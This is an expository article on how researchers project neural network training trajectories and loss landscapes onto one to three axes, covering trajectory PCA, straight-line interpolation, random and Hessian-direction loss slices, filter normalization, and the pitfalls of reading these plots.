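# Low-dimensional projections of neural network training trajectories and loss landscapes

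## What is projected, and how principal components make a picture of training

Training a neural network is a search through a space with one dimension for every adjustable number in the network, and modern networks have millions or billions of them. Low-dimensional projections plot that search, or the loss landscape around it, on one, two or three axes. Researchers use them to compare training methods, to judge how rough the landscape is and, more recently, to divide training into stages. Many of these plots use principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique from 1901. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to determine what the finished plot is evidence for.

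### Parameters, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that passes an input x, such as an image or a stretch of text, through a chain of simple operations to compute an output. The adjustable numbers in those operations are the network's parameters, or weights, and θ is the list of all d of them, treated as a point in d-dimensional space. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) reports that d is about 25 million for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and that language models with more than a billion parameters were already common.

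The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on its training data. It is usually an average of the errors on the individual examples. Training starts from random parameters and repeats one small step a great many times. In the simplest version, which appears in Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

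The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, and the learning rate η scales the step. Each step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, which adds some noise to the path.

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, but that the process is hard to understand because its dynamics are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional. A full printout of 25 million numbers is useless to a reader. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) remark in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* that a plot only has room for a line or a surface. Somebody therefore has to choose which one or two directions to draw.

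Researchers also don't usually keep every step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one training step. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open OLMo language models, saves at least one every 1,000 steps and has published 267 for one of the models, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). Researchers often use only some of the saved checkpoints. The experiments in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) use 27 checkpoints from the 143,000 steps of Pythia, another open family of language models, and eleven of those fall within the first 512 steps. For the first stage of OLMo3, which lasted about 1.41 million steps, they use 21. The full sequence of parameter vectors that a network passes through is its parameter trajectory, but a plot often shows only a few dozen unevenly spaced points from it.

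### Three objects behind similar plots

The published pictures resemble one another: a curve, some contour lines, two axes. They can show quite different things.

Take a point θ* in parameter space, usually the end of training, and two directions p and q. A loss slice is the function

f(a, b) = L(θ* + a p + b q),

drawn as contours or as a surface over the (a, b) plane. Every point of that plane is a complete network. To fill a grid of 50 by 50 points, one sets the parameters to 2,500 different values in turn and measures the loss of each resulting network on the data. Training may never have come near most of them, and time does not appear in the plot at all.

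A projected parameter trajectory instead uses the checkpoints and requires no loss values. If p and q are perpendicular unit vectors, the checkpoint θ(t) has coordinates a = (θ(t) − θ*)·p and b = (θ(t) − θ*)·q, and the plot joins these points in order. Each point is the perpendicular projection of a checkpoint onto the plane. The checkpoint usually lies off the plane, at a distance the plot doesn't show.

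Plots that put a training path and loss contours on the same axes are easy to misread. Li and colleagues made such plots for several training runs, marking successive passes through the data with dots. Each dot is the projection of a checkpoint onto the plane, and the contour under it gives the loss at that projection, not at the checkpoint itself. Suppose a network has three parameters and loss L = x² + y² + z², plotted on the plane z = 0. A checkpoint at (1, 1, 3) has a loss of 11, but its projection is (1, 1, 0), where the loss is 2. If training then reduces z to 0 without changing x or y, the loss falls from 11 to 2 but the dot does not move. Li and colleagues also urge caution in judging the shape of a surface after a "dramatic dimensionality reduction".

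A projected output trajectory uses a network's outputs instead of its parameters. Researchers run every checkpoint on the same inputs and record the outputs as one long row per checkpoint. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, did this for small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that they had trained on regression problems. They used 512 input sequences with 16 predictions on each, so each checkpoint is represented by 8,192 numbers instead of 2.65 million parameters. Other work fills the rows with different quantities. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses residuals, meaning predictions minus correct answers, and the ICLR Blogposts tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* uses the loss on each of a fixed set of examples.

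Parameters and outputs need separate pictures because distance in one space is not distance in the other. With the common ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing what the network computes, as Li and colleagues note. The parameter vector has jumped a long way and the row of outputs is identical. (The same fact distorts loss slices, which is why they rescale their plotting directions by a procedure called filter normalization.)

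### PCA of a trajectory, step by step

Parameter trajectories and output trajectories are both lists of points in many dimensions, and drawing either on a flat plot requires two directions. PCA computes these directions from the points themselves. It creates new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). PC1 is the direction along which the points spread out most, PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to PC1, and so on.

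PCA applied to checkpoints is called trajectory PCA, or essential dynamics when the researcher is interested in the shape of the resulting curve. Carroll and colleagues trace the method to 1993 work by Amadei and others and list later uses in molecular biology and neuroscience.

1. Stack the n checkpoints as the rows of a matrix X, which then has n rows and d columns. For an output trajectory, d is the number of recorded outputs.
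2. Average the rows and subtract that mean row from each of them. Call the result Y. The origin now sits at the average point of the trajectory.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition Y = UΣVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are unit vectors at right angles to one another in the d-dimensional space, and these are the principal components. Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are also perpendicular unit vectors, with one entry per checkpoint.
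4. Read off the results. The PC score of a checkpoint along component k is the dot product of its row in Y with vₖ, which equals σₖ times the matching entry of uₖ. The variance share of component k is σₖ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

Plotting the PC2 scores against the PC1 scores gives the usual curve in the plane. Carroll and colleagues call a plot of one score against the training step a PC-over-time curve. Li and colleagues subtract the final parameters instead of the mean, so their percentages describe spread around the end of training and are not strictly shares of variance.

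Textbooks usually define the components as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is YᵀY up to a constant factor. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. For ResNet-50, the covariance matrix would have 25 million rows and columns, or about 625 trillion entries. The much smaller matrix G = YYᵀ contains the same information. It holds the inner products between the centred checkpoints, so for 100 checkpoints it has 10,000 entries.

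To see why it suffices, suppose that u is a unit eigenvector of G with a positive eigenvalue λ, so that YYᵀu = λu. Multiply both sides on the left by Yᵀ:

YᵀY(Yᵀu) = λ(Yᵀu).

So Yᵀu is an eigenvector of the huge matrix, with the same eigenvalue. Its length is √λ, so dividing by √λ gives the principal component v. The scores are Yv = YYᵀu/√λ = √λ u, which can be computed directly from the small matrix's eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Here λ is the σ² of the list above. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use this method in their analysis of trajectories, and it is standard practice when variables outnumber observations. *Principal component analysis revisited*, a paper on genetic evaluation, recommends the small matrix whenever there are no more individuals than traits.

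The small matrix also limits the number of components. The centred rows sum to zero, so G times a vector of ones is zero, and at most n − 1 eigenvalues are nonzero. The 21 checkpoints from OLMo3's first stage can therefore yield at most 20 components, however many parameters the model has.

The curve depends only on the distances between checkpoints, because the scores come from G and we can compute G from those distances alone. Which layer moved, what the moved weights do and whether the loss fell can affect the curve only through the distances. Two runs with the same table of distances therefore have the same curve, up to mirror images, even if only one of the networks learned anything.

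### Three checkpoints by hand

Consider a network with three parameters and three checkpoints on a straight line. The mean of the three rows is (3, 1, 4).

| Checkpoint | Parameters | Minus the mean | PC1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2) | (−2, −1, −2) | −3 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (5, 2, 6) | (2, 1, 2) | 3 |

The inner products of the centred rows form a matrix G with rows (9, 0, −9), (0, 0, 0) and (−9, 0, 9). The unit vector u = (−1, 0, 1)/√2 is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue 18. The eigenvalues sum to the total of G's diagonal entries, which is also 18, so no variance is left for a second component. PC1 is the direction of the line, (2, 1, 2)/3, and its variance share is 100%. The scores √18 · u are −3, 0 and 3, which are the signed distances from the middle point. PC1 has a 100% share for any set of distinct points on a line, in any number of dimensions.

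A high variance share means that the plot omits little of the trajectory's spread, but even a straight line, which has very little structure to see, can have a high share. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), a study of networks trained to satisfy differential equations, reports that PC1 and PC2 captured 79.7% and 12.5% of the variance of a parameter trajectory. The paper infers that the projected path gives "a great deal of insight" into the optimizer's route. The plane does contain most of the spread, but the variance shares don't show whether the route through it reflects anything about the problem.

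If the middle checkpoint moves to (4, 3, 2), three units off the line at a right angle, PC1 keeps its direction and its scores of −3, 0 and 3, but its share of the variance drops to 75%. PC2 accounts for the other 25%. Its scores are −1, 2 and −1, so they rise to a turning point at the middle checkpoint and then fall.

If the PC1 scores rise from every checkpoint to the next, the PC2 scores must change direction at least once, provided PC2 has any variance. This follows from the algebra of PCA. Because the data are centred, scores on different components are uncorrelated, and PC2 scores that only rose or only fell would be correlated with the PC1 scores. The timing of the turn might still be informative.

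### What developmental interpretability wants from the picture

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training, and especially when. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field's central claim as the idea that many properties which are hard to analyse in one fixed checkpoint become intelligible through the process that produced them. That process is thought to have measurable signatures, including developmental stages (intervals in which the network acquires some identifiable behaviour or internal structure) and phase transitions between them. Researchers in the field ask, for instance, which stages precede the formation of a given mechanism. They can test each checkpoint for a mechanism they already suspect, but they can make a projection without having one in mind. A projection needs only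 checkpoints and perhaps some inputs, and researchers hope that a bend in the curve marks a place worth inspecting more closely.

The ordinary loss curve is a poor guide to such places because a bump in it may come from either a batch of gibberish or a real new capability, as ICLR Blogposts' tutorial observes. The tutorial's demonstration uses a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. This task is known for grokking, in which the network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time and then abruptly generalizes. PCA of the losses on held-out examples gives a path that changes direction just when the validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) drops sharply.

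That is encouraging, but the tutorial picked grokking because the transition is plain without PCA, so any useful method should detect it. When the loss curve is smooth and the PCA curve is the main evidence for a stage, the greater concern is a bend where nothing happened. A single run with a known transition provides little evidence about how often that occurs. Carroll and colleagues warn that interpreting PCA of time series "requires care". Among the works they cite is that of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, who showed that a long random walk in many dimensions also gives smooth curves, with most of the variance in the first few components. Since a random walk involves no data or task, a bend should be read as the boundary of a stage only after checking whether the picture would look the same if nothing had been learned.

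## Loss plots along straight lines and random planes

Loss slices contain no trajectory, so a random walk cannot imitate them. Their weak point is the choice of direction, which settles in advance much of what the plot can show. The simplest slice takes its direction from two checkpoints, the first and the last. Write θ₀ for the initial parameters and θ_T for the final ones, and join them with a straight line:

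θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T, with α running from 0 to 1.

One loads the averaged parameters into the network at each of perhaps 50 values of α, measures the loss, and plots it against α. Training takes a different, curved route between the same two points.

### From the first checkpoint to the last

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) introduced this plot in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* to test for obstacles. Researchers had long feared that training would get stuck in local minima, points where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby but still high. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. Finer sampling, with 200 points along the line and again within its first and last hundredths, showed no small bumps. The curve for a recurrent language model was similarly simple. A convolutional image classifier had one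 low barrier near the start, and a Boltzmann machine (an older type of generative network) had a second minimum on the line, which the training run went around. The paper concludes that the tasks on which gradient descent succeeds are "relatively easy to optimize".

Goodfellow and colleagues give a model small enough to check by hand. It has two weights, computes y = w₁w₂x, and should output 1 when x is 1, so its loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². On the line from the origin to the solution (1, 1), both weights equal α and the loss is (1 − α²)². The loss starts flat and then falls to zero without rising, much like the plots of real networks. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) also have zero loss, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the loss is about 0.32, so the straight line between them crosses a barrier. Yet both solutions lie on the curve w₂ = 1/w₁, where the loss is zero everywhere. A barrier on the straight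 line between two networks therefore doesn't mean that every path between them crosses one.

The smooth descent was also partly a feature of MNIST. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment on larger image classifiers. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line and fell only close to the end. For a ResNet-50 trained on the much larger ImageNet, Frankle measured the loss at 100 points along the line and found no fall before the final point.

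Frankle also drew lines to the final parameters from checkpoints partway through training. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the line from step 16, out of 62,560, already crossed a barrier. The barriers disappeared again when the starting checkpoint came later, after 2,000 steps for one network and 8,000 for the other. The original line may therefore have no barriers because an untrained network's loss is so high that almost any path from it leads to lower loss.

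Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, studied when the loss falls along the whole line. They trained many networks under different settings and found three common causes of a rise in loss along the way: large learning rates, adaptive optimizers such as Adam (which set a separate step size for each parameter), and batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of a layer to a standard mean and variance. Among their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers with batch normalization and ordinary gradient descent, the loss fell along the whole line for all 116 networks trained at learning rates up to 0.1, but for none of the 16 trained at a learning rate of 3. The networks whose loss rose along the line still trained without much difficulty, which is evidence against treating a steady fall as a sign of an easy task.

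Lucas and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the path that the network's outputs, rather than its parameters, take as α goes from 0 to 1. If the error is squared distance to a target and the outputs end exactly at the target, the loss can rise only while the outputs are moving away from it, and their path must then turn through at least 90 degrees to reach it. They prove that if the path turns less than this in total, the loss falls all the way. In their experiments, networks whose parameters had moved further during training had output paths that turned more, and these networks more often had bumps in the loss along the line.

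Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, dispute that distance explains the bumps in general. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at three fixed learning rates. The highest rate moves the parameters furthest, but the loss fell steadily along the line at both the highest and lowest rates and not at the middle one. The two findings can both hold if bumps tend to appear with greater distance across many configurations, but other settings can override that tendency. Their main result is that the shape of the loss curve along the line is a poor guide to accuracy, and the combinations below show why.

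| Change to the training of the ResNet | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet | Falls steadily | Higher |
| Use less training data | Falls steadily | Lower |
| Fix the learning rate at 0.01 | Plateau | Higher |
| Shrink the weights more strongly at each step | Plateau | Lower |

In another experiment, Vlaar and Frankle took networks with a barrier on the line and restarted training from the top of the barrier. The restarted networks learned faster and reached higher test accuracy than those trained from scratch. They also varied one block of layers at a time while holding the others at their final values, and some blocks had barriers even though the line for the whole network was flat. Block-by-block plots therefore show differences in sensitivity between parts of the network that the usual plot hides, but they don't predict performance.

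Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how far training strays from the line. They plotted each checkpoint's position along the line against its distance from the line and got neat arcs, but random walks produced neat arcs too. In a space of many dimensions, the part of a random walk before time t is almost exactly perpendicular to the part after it. The start, the current position and the end therefore form an almost right-angled triangle, so by Thales's theorem the current position lies close to a circle whose diameter is the line from start to end. The arc's shape is thus not evidence about training, as they warn, but its height can be. For one MNIST network, the line accounted for at least two-thirds of the length of the parameter vector throughout training.

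### Random planes and the size of the weights

A surface plot needs two directions. Researchers usually centre the slice on a trained network θ* and choose random directions p and q by sampling each entry independently from a normal distribution. In high dimensions, two such vectors are almost perpendicular.

How steep the resulting surface looks depends on the size of the weights. With ReLU units, that size is partly arbitrary, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, the two-weight model computes the same function with zero loss at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss to (1 − 1.1 × 1.1)² = 0.044 in the first case and to (1 − 10.1 × 0.2)² = 1.04 in the second. A plot with equal steps in both weights would therefore show a gentle minimum at the first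 point and a sharp one at the second, even though the function is the same.

Li and colleagues found this distortion when comparing small-batch and large-batch training. A popular hypothesis held that small batches lead to flat minima, that large batches lead to sharp ones, and that flat minima generalize better to new data. The researchers trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images, and plotted the loss on the line through both solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp, as the hypothesis predicts. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights at every step, the small-batch solution looked sharper instead, though it still had the better test error. The plots reversed because the size of the weights had changed. Small batches mean more steps per pass through the data, so weight decay shrinks those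 networks' weights more, and a fixed disturbance is larger relative to small weights.

Their remedy, filter normalization, rescales the random direction to match the network. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of an ordinary layer. If p_{i,j} is the part of the direction that belongs to filter j of layer i, and θ_{i,j} is the filter itself, the replacement is

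p_{i,j} ← (p_{i,j} / ‖p_{i,j}‖) · ‖θ_{i,j}‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the two-weight model each weight is its own filter. The direction (1, 1) stays as it is at the first network and becomes (10, 0.1) at the second. A step of size a now gives the loss (1 − (1 + a)²)² in both cases, so the false difference in sharpness is gone.

Normalization also sets the scale of the axis. Each filter in the direction has the same norm as the corresponding filter in the network, so at a = 1 the added noise is as large as the learned weights. A plot on that scale extends far beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the minimum.

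### Sharpness, skip connections and what the pictures were evidence for

With normalized directions, Li and colleagues still found large-batch minima slightly sharper than small-batch ones, and the sharper minima had higher test error. For example, a 56-layer ResNet trained with weight decay had a test error of 5.89% with batches of 128 and 10.59% with batches of 4,096. Li and colleagues judge sharpness by the width of the contours and report that it "correlates well" with test error across the networks they plotted.

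This is weaker evidence for the flat-minimum hypothesis than it may seem. The paper compares three treatments of the random direction (no normalization, layer by layer, filter by filter) and recommends the third partly because its plots agree best with test error. Citing that agreement as independent support for the hypothesis is therefore circular. The invariance argument for rescaling doesn't depend on the agreement, but it doesn't show that filters are the only reasonable unit.

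Their best-known pictures show the effect of skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers past it and add it to the output. They trained ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10, with and without these connections, and plotted the loss on a random plane through each trained network. At 20 layers, the plots for the two versions looked much alike. At 56 and 110 layers, the loss around the networks with skip connections still formed a smooth bowl, while the loss around those without them was jagged, with steep walls and scattered dips.

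| Layers | Test error with skip connections | Test error without | Training error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.37% | 8.18% | 0.56% |
| 56 | 5.89% | 10.83% | 0.70% |
| 110 | 5.79% | 16.44% | 8.73% |

(The two deeper networks without skip connections needed a lower initial learning rate, 0.01 instead of 0.1.)

The contrast is large and fits the known difficulty of training deep networks without skip connections. At 110 layers, though, the plots are centred on different kinds of points, because the network with skip connections fitted its training data almost perfectly and the plain network did not. This objection is weaker at 56 layers, where the plain network also fits almost all of its training data.

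Li and colleagues also suggest why deep plain networks fail to train at all. Initial losses are usually below 2.5, and in the smoother plots the central bowl rises to a loss of 4 or more, so they think training starts inside the bowl for those networks. For deep plain networks, they think it starts in the jagged region, where gradients are useless. This explanation is speculative because the initial network doesn't lie in the plotted plane, and the region a point belongs to can't be determined from its loss alone.

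In *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, Gabdullin (2024) plotted several popular image networks and found that for many of them the loss rose so high that the rest of the surface was unreadable. Filter normalization did not prevent this in any network prone to it, although a different measure of filter length sometimes helped. Normalization limits how much the weights change, but not how much the layers' outputs change as a result.

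Batch normalization causes much of the trouble. In normal use, the layer rescales its inputs with averages stored during training, which no longer fit once the weights have changed. A ResNet's loss exploded when the layer used the stored averages but behaved well when it recomputed them from each batch. Lucas and colleagues had avoided the same problem on their lines by recomputing the averages at every point, which required an extra pass through the training data each time. But a plot made with recomputed averages shows a different function from the one people deploy.

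The plotting range may also contribute. Gabdullin varies both coefficients from −20 to 20. Taken at face value, this means the noise at the edge of the plot is twenty times as large as the weights, and it would be surprising if a network still worked with that much noise. However, two of the networks, MobileNet and a vision transformer, showed no explosion in any mode.

### A random slice averages the curvature

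Random directions limit even a perfectly scaled plot. At a point where the gradient is zero, the shape of the loss nearby depends on the Hessian H, the d × d matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d are orthogonal unit vectors, and the eigenvalue κᵢ is the curvature along eᵢ. The loss curves upward along eᵢ if κᵢ is positive and downward if κᵢ is negative. A point with curvatures of both signs is a saddle.

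Step a distance s along a unit vector v. Close to θ*,

L(θ* + s v) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ s² vᵀHv, where vᵀHv = Σᵢ κᵢ (v·eᵢ)².

The squares (v·eᵢ)² add up to 1 because v has unit length. If v is random, all directions are alike, so each square is 1/d on average. The expected curvature along v is therefore

E[vᵀHv] = (κ₁ + … + κ_d)/d = trace(H)/d,

which is the average of all the eigenvalues. Individual random directions scatter around it with variance

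Var[vᵀHv] = 2/(d + 2) × (variance of the eigenvalues),

so in high dimensions they scatter very little unless the eigenvalues vary enormously.

If d = 10,000, with 9,900 eigenvalues of +1 and 100 of −1, the average eigenvalue is (9,900 − 100)/10,000 = 0.98. The eigenvalues have variance 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, so the curvature along a random direction v has variance 2 × 0.0396/10,002 and a standard deviation of about 0.003. A slice along v curves downward only if more than half of v's squared length lies in the 100 directions with negative eigenvalues. That share is typically 1%, give or take 0.14 percentage points, so a random draw will almost never produce such a slice.

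A random plane also makes this point look like a minimum. Its two curvatures are both within about 0.01 of 0.98, so the contours are nearly circular. But gradient descent with learning rate η would leave this point, because any small displacement along a direction in which the loss falls grows by a factor of 1 + η at each step.

Li and colleagues checked whether their plots depended on the random draw. Ten random directions around one network gave nearly the same curve, and repeated random planes around a network with a jagged loss surface differed in detail but were all jagged. The plots are therefore repeatable, but they can still miss features of the landscape. In the example above, every random direction gives the same bowl and misses the saddle.

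"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" addresses the danger that a plot can hide downward curvature. Downward curvature in a plane means the full surface has it too, but a convex-looking plane shows only that upward curvature dominates on average. As a further check, the paper reports the most negative and most positive eigenvalues of the Hessian across its plots. In the convex-looking regions, the negative eigenvalue was tiny by comparison, below 1% of the positive one in magnitude over much of the plot for one architecture. In the 10,000-dimensional example the ratio would be 100%, so the check would catch that saddle. The check is weaker when the largest eigenvalue is an outlier. If the top curvature is 100, the ratio stays below 1% even with a thousand directions of curvature −0.9.

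The same averaging hides flat directions. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. A random slice has curvature 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. If all 10,000 eigenvalues are instead 0.01, every slice has curvature 0.01. A random plane therefore shows nearly the same shallow bowl for both minima, even though the first is flat in 99% of its directions and the second in none. This matters in developmental interpretability because the local learning coefficient measures this kind of degeneracy. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that coefficient at successive checkpoints.

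### Plotting along Hessian eigenvectors

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, worked out the averaging argument for random planes. Their test case is an artificial function with a known saddle. In a version of the experiment in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes through the saddle showed it as a saddle. Instead of random directions, they recommend using the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues as the two axes. In the example of 10,000 dimensions, this gives the surface ½(a² − b²), which is clearly a saddle.

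The Hessian H of a large network is too big to write out in full, but the method only needs the products of H with particular vectors. Software can compute each product with about as much computation as a few gradients, and standard algorithms use repeated products to find the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Böttcher and Wheeler applied this method to image classifiers with up to about seven million parameters.

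They also dispute Li and colleagues' claim that the curvatures in a random plot are weighted averages of those of the full surface, and say that the averages are over the entries of the Hessian instead. The disagreement seems to be about coordinates. By the formula above, vᵀHv is a weighted average of the κᵢ for any unit vector v, including the directions of greatest and least curvature within the plane. Both papers reach the same practical conclusion about apparent convexity.

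"Hessian axes" can mean two things, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses. Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019) had already suggested eigenvectors as plotting axes in *GradVis*, but they used those of the two largest eigenvalues, as does Gabdullin. These axes show where the loss rises most steeply around a network. In the saddle example, both eigenvalues would be +1, and the plot would again be a bowl.

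Chatzimichailidis and colleagues plotted one training run of a small image classifier in several planes. In a random plane, the loss surface was noisy and fairly flat, and the path hardly left its starting point. In the plane of the top two eigenvectors, the path visibly ran downhill into a valley. The difference came only from the choice of axes, since the run and the loss function were the same.

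Plotting the loss along the directions of most positive and most negative curvature has the opposite bias to plotting it along random directions. A plane with one axis of each kind shows the same saddle whether the loss curves downward in one direction or in 5,000. A random slice shows the average curvature but not the extremes, so the two plots are more useful together than either is alone. A list of the leading Hessian eigenvalues at both ends of the spectrum, which the computation of the extreme directions also produces, is more informative still.

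### Where the plots remain useful

Since random slices measure average curvature, they can serve as instruments for doing so. Böttcher and Wheeler fit a parabola to the loss along each of many random lines and average the results, which gives an estimate of the Hessian's trace without any second derivatives. Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, use many random lines to measure roughness, partly because two-dimensional plots depend on the directions that one happens to draw. For a loss f(x) along a line from x = l to x = r, they compute

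T(f) = (1/(r − l)) · (1/(max f − min f)) · ∫ |f′(x)| dx.

T equals 1/(r − l) for a loss that only rises, and every extra wiggle increases it. The index is computed from the variance of T across random directions. In a comparison of two loss functions for training a network to solve the same equation, the one that gave more accurate solutions also had the smoother surrounding landscape. Unlike a single surface plot, such an index allows comparison across many random draws.

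Loss plots along lines and planes through specific networks support stronger conclusions than plots along random ones, because the networks lie on them. Lucas and colleagues trained two copies of RoBERTa, a transformer language model, on Esperanto text and plotted the loss on planes through three networks at a time, such as two initial networks and one trained one. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from either initial network to either trained one. That claim is exact up to the spacing of the grid, but the rest of each plane supports no conclusion about other routes.

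Random axes are close to useless for plotting the path of training. Li and colleagues cite the expected size of the cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions, which is roughly √(2/(πd)). For a network with 25 million parameters this is 0.00016, so a movement of length 1 typically has a length of 0.00016 when projected onto a random axis. When they plotted a real run on two random axes, almost none of its motion appeared, and the little that did looked like noise. When they replaced one of the axes with the line from the first checkpoint to the last, the path looked straight, but only because the remaining random axis still captured almost none of the motion. Both axes have to be derived from the path to show how it bends.

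## Parameter trajectories drawn in their own principal components

Projecting a training path onto a random plane shows almost none of its movement, so researchers use the path's first two principal components (PC1 and PC2) instead. These keep more of the path's variance than any other pair of perpendicular axes.

Li and colleagues took the failure of random axes to capture much variation as a sign that training paths are low-dimensional, but this failure can't show how many dimensions a path occupies. In their plots, the line from the first checkpoint to the last captured orders of magnitude more variation than a random direction did. In a network with d parameters, however, a random direction captures 1/d of the path's variance on average, no matter how many dimensions the path uses. With 25 million parameters, a direction that captures just 1% of the variance captures 250,000 times as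 much as the average random direction.

### The first plots

In *Multi-layer Perceptron Error Surfaces* (2000), Gallagher proposed using PCA to draw the learning paths of simple layered networks. Gallagher and Downs described the method in a 2003 journal article, *Visualization of learning in multilayer perceptron networks using principal component analysis*. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein credit trajectory PCA to a later source, a 2016 workshop paper by Eliana Lorch.

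Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained a convolutional network with 819,557 parameters on MNIST for 200 passes through the data, saved the parameters after each pass, and applied principal component analysis to them. The first two components accounted for 81.39% of the variance and the first ten for 95.63%. Lipton speculated that such smooth, low-dimensional paths might help predict where in parameter space to search next.

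Lipton also trained five copies from the same initial parameters, each with the data in a different order. The copies ended far apart, and all pairs were about equally far from each other, which Lipton took as a sign of strong symmetry in parameter space. Independent random displacements would also end about equally far apart, because in a space of many dimensions two displacements of length r are almost perpendicular, which puts their endpoints about r√2 apart. Since the copies diverge, a plane that fits one run may not fit another run of the same network on the same data.

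### Lorch's oscillations

Lorch (2016), in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, saved parameters far more often and examined many more components. Lorch trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 145,578 parameters for 5,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every five steps, and saved 2,000 checkpoints of an MNIST network. Lorch then computed the top twelve components of each path, plotted the path on all 66 pairs and 220 triples of them, and picked the published plots by hand.

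Some of the plots showed circles, and others showed Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two oscillations of different frequencies trace together. Lorch tentatively attributed these shapes to momentum, a feature of many training methods that makes each step include part of the previous one. Near a minimum, gradient descent with momentum behaves like a set of damped springs, which oscillate. Because the loops appeared with both ordinary momentum and Adam, Lorch thought such oscillation might be a general feature of gradient-based training.

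Running PCA on only the first half of the checkpoints would test this. If the parameters oscillate like a spring, the period in training steps shouldn't change. If the loops instead come from applying PCA to a long path, the period should be shorter. Lorch listed the effect of using different segments of training as an open question. A blog post by hardmath123 (2020), *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, points out that PCA of human genetic data, which involves no training, had produced periodic patterns in a 1994 book.

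Lorch also found that in every successful run, the PC1 score rose throughout, while the PC2 score rose and then fell, usually turning around the halfway point. Lorch wrote that "we don't yet know what these components represent" and wondered whether pushing the parameters along PC1 could speed up training. PC2 has to turn somewhere if PC1 rises throughout, so that part of the pattern needs no explanation from training. The steady rise of PC1 and the single turn of PC2 near the middle still need explaining. Lorch found both across two datasets, several optimizers and many settings, so they are robust, but for the same reason it is hard to see how they could carry information about any particular run.

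Some features of the plots did depend on the training method. The paths were dense and jagged with low momentum and formed sparse, sweeping arcs with high momentum, as expected, since momentum discourages sharp changes of direction.

### Loss contours under the path

Li and colleagues combined these paths with loss contours. They save the network after every pass through the data, subtract the final parameters θₙ from each earlier checkpoint, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix:

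M = [θ₀ − θₙ; θ₁ − θₙ; … ; θₙ₋₁ − θₙ].

"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" applies PCA to a matrix M, whose rows are the differences between each earlier checkpoint and the final parameters θₙ, and keeps the two directions that explain the most variation. It plots the loss on the plane through θₙ along those directions and marks each checkpoint's projection with a dot. For the nine-layer network also used in the paper's comparison of small and large batches, these two directions accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation, depending on the run.

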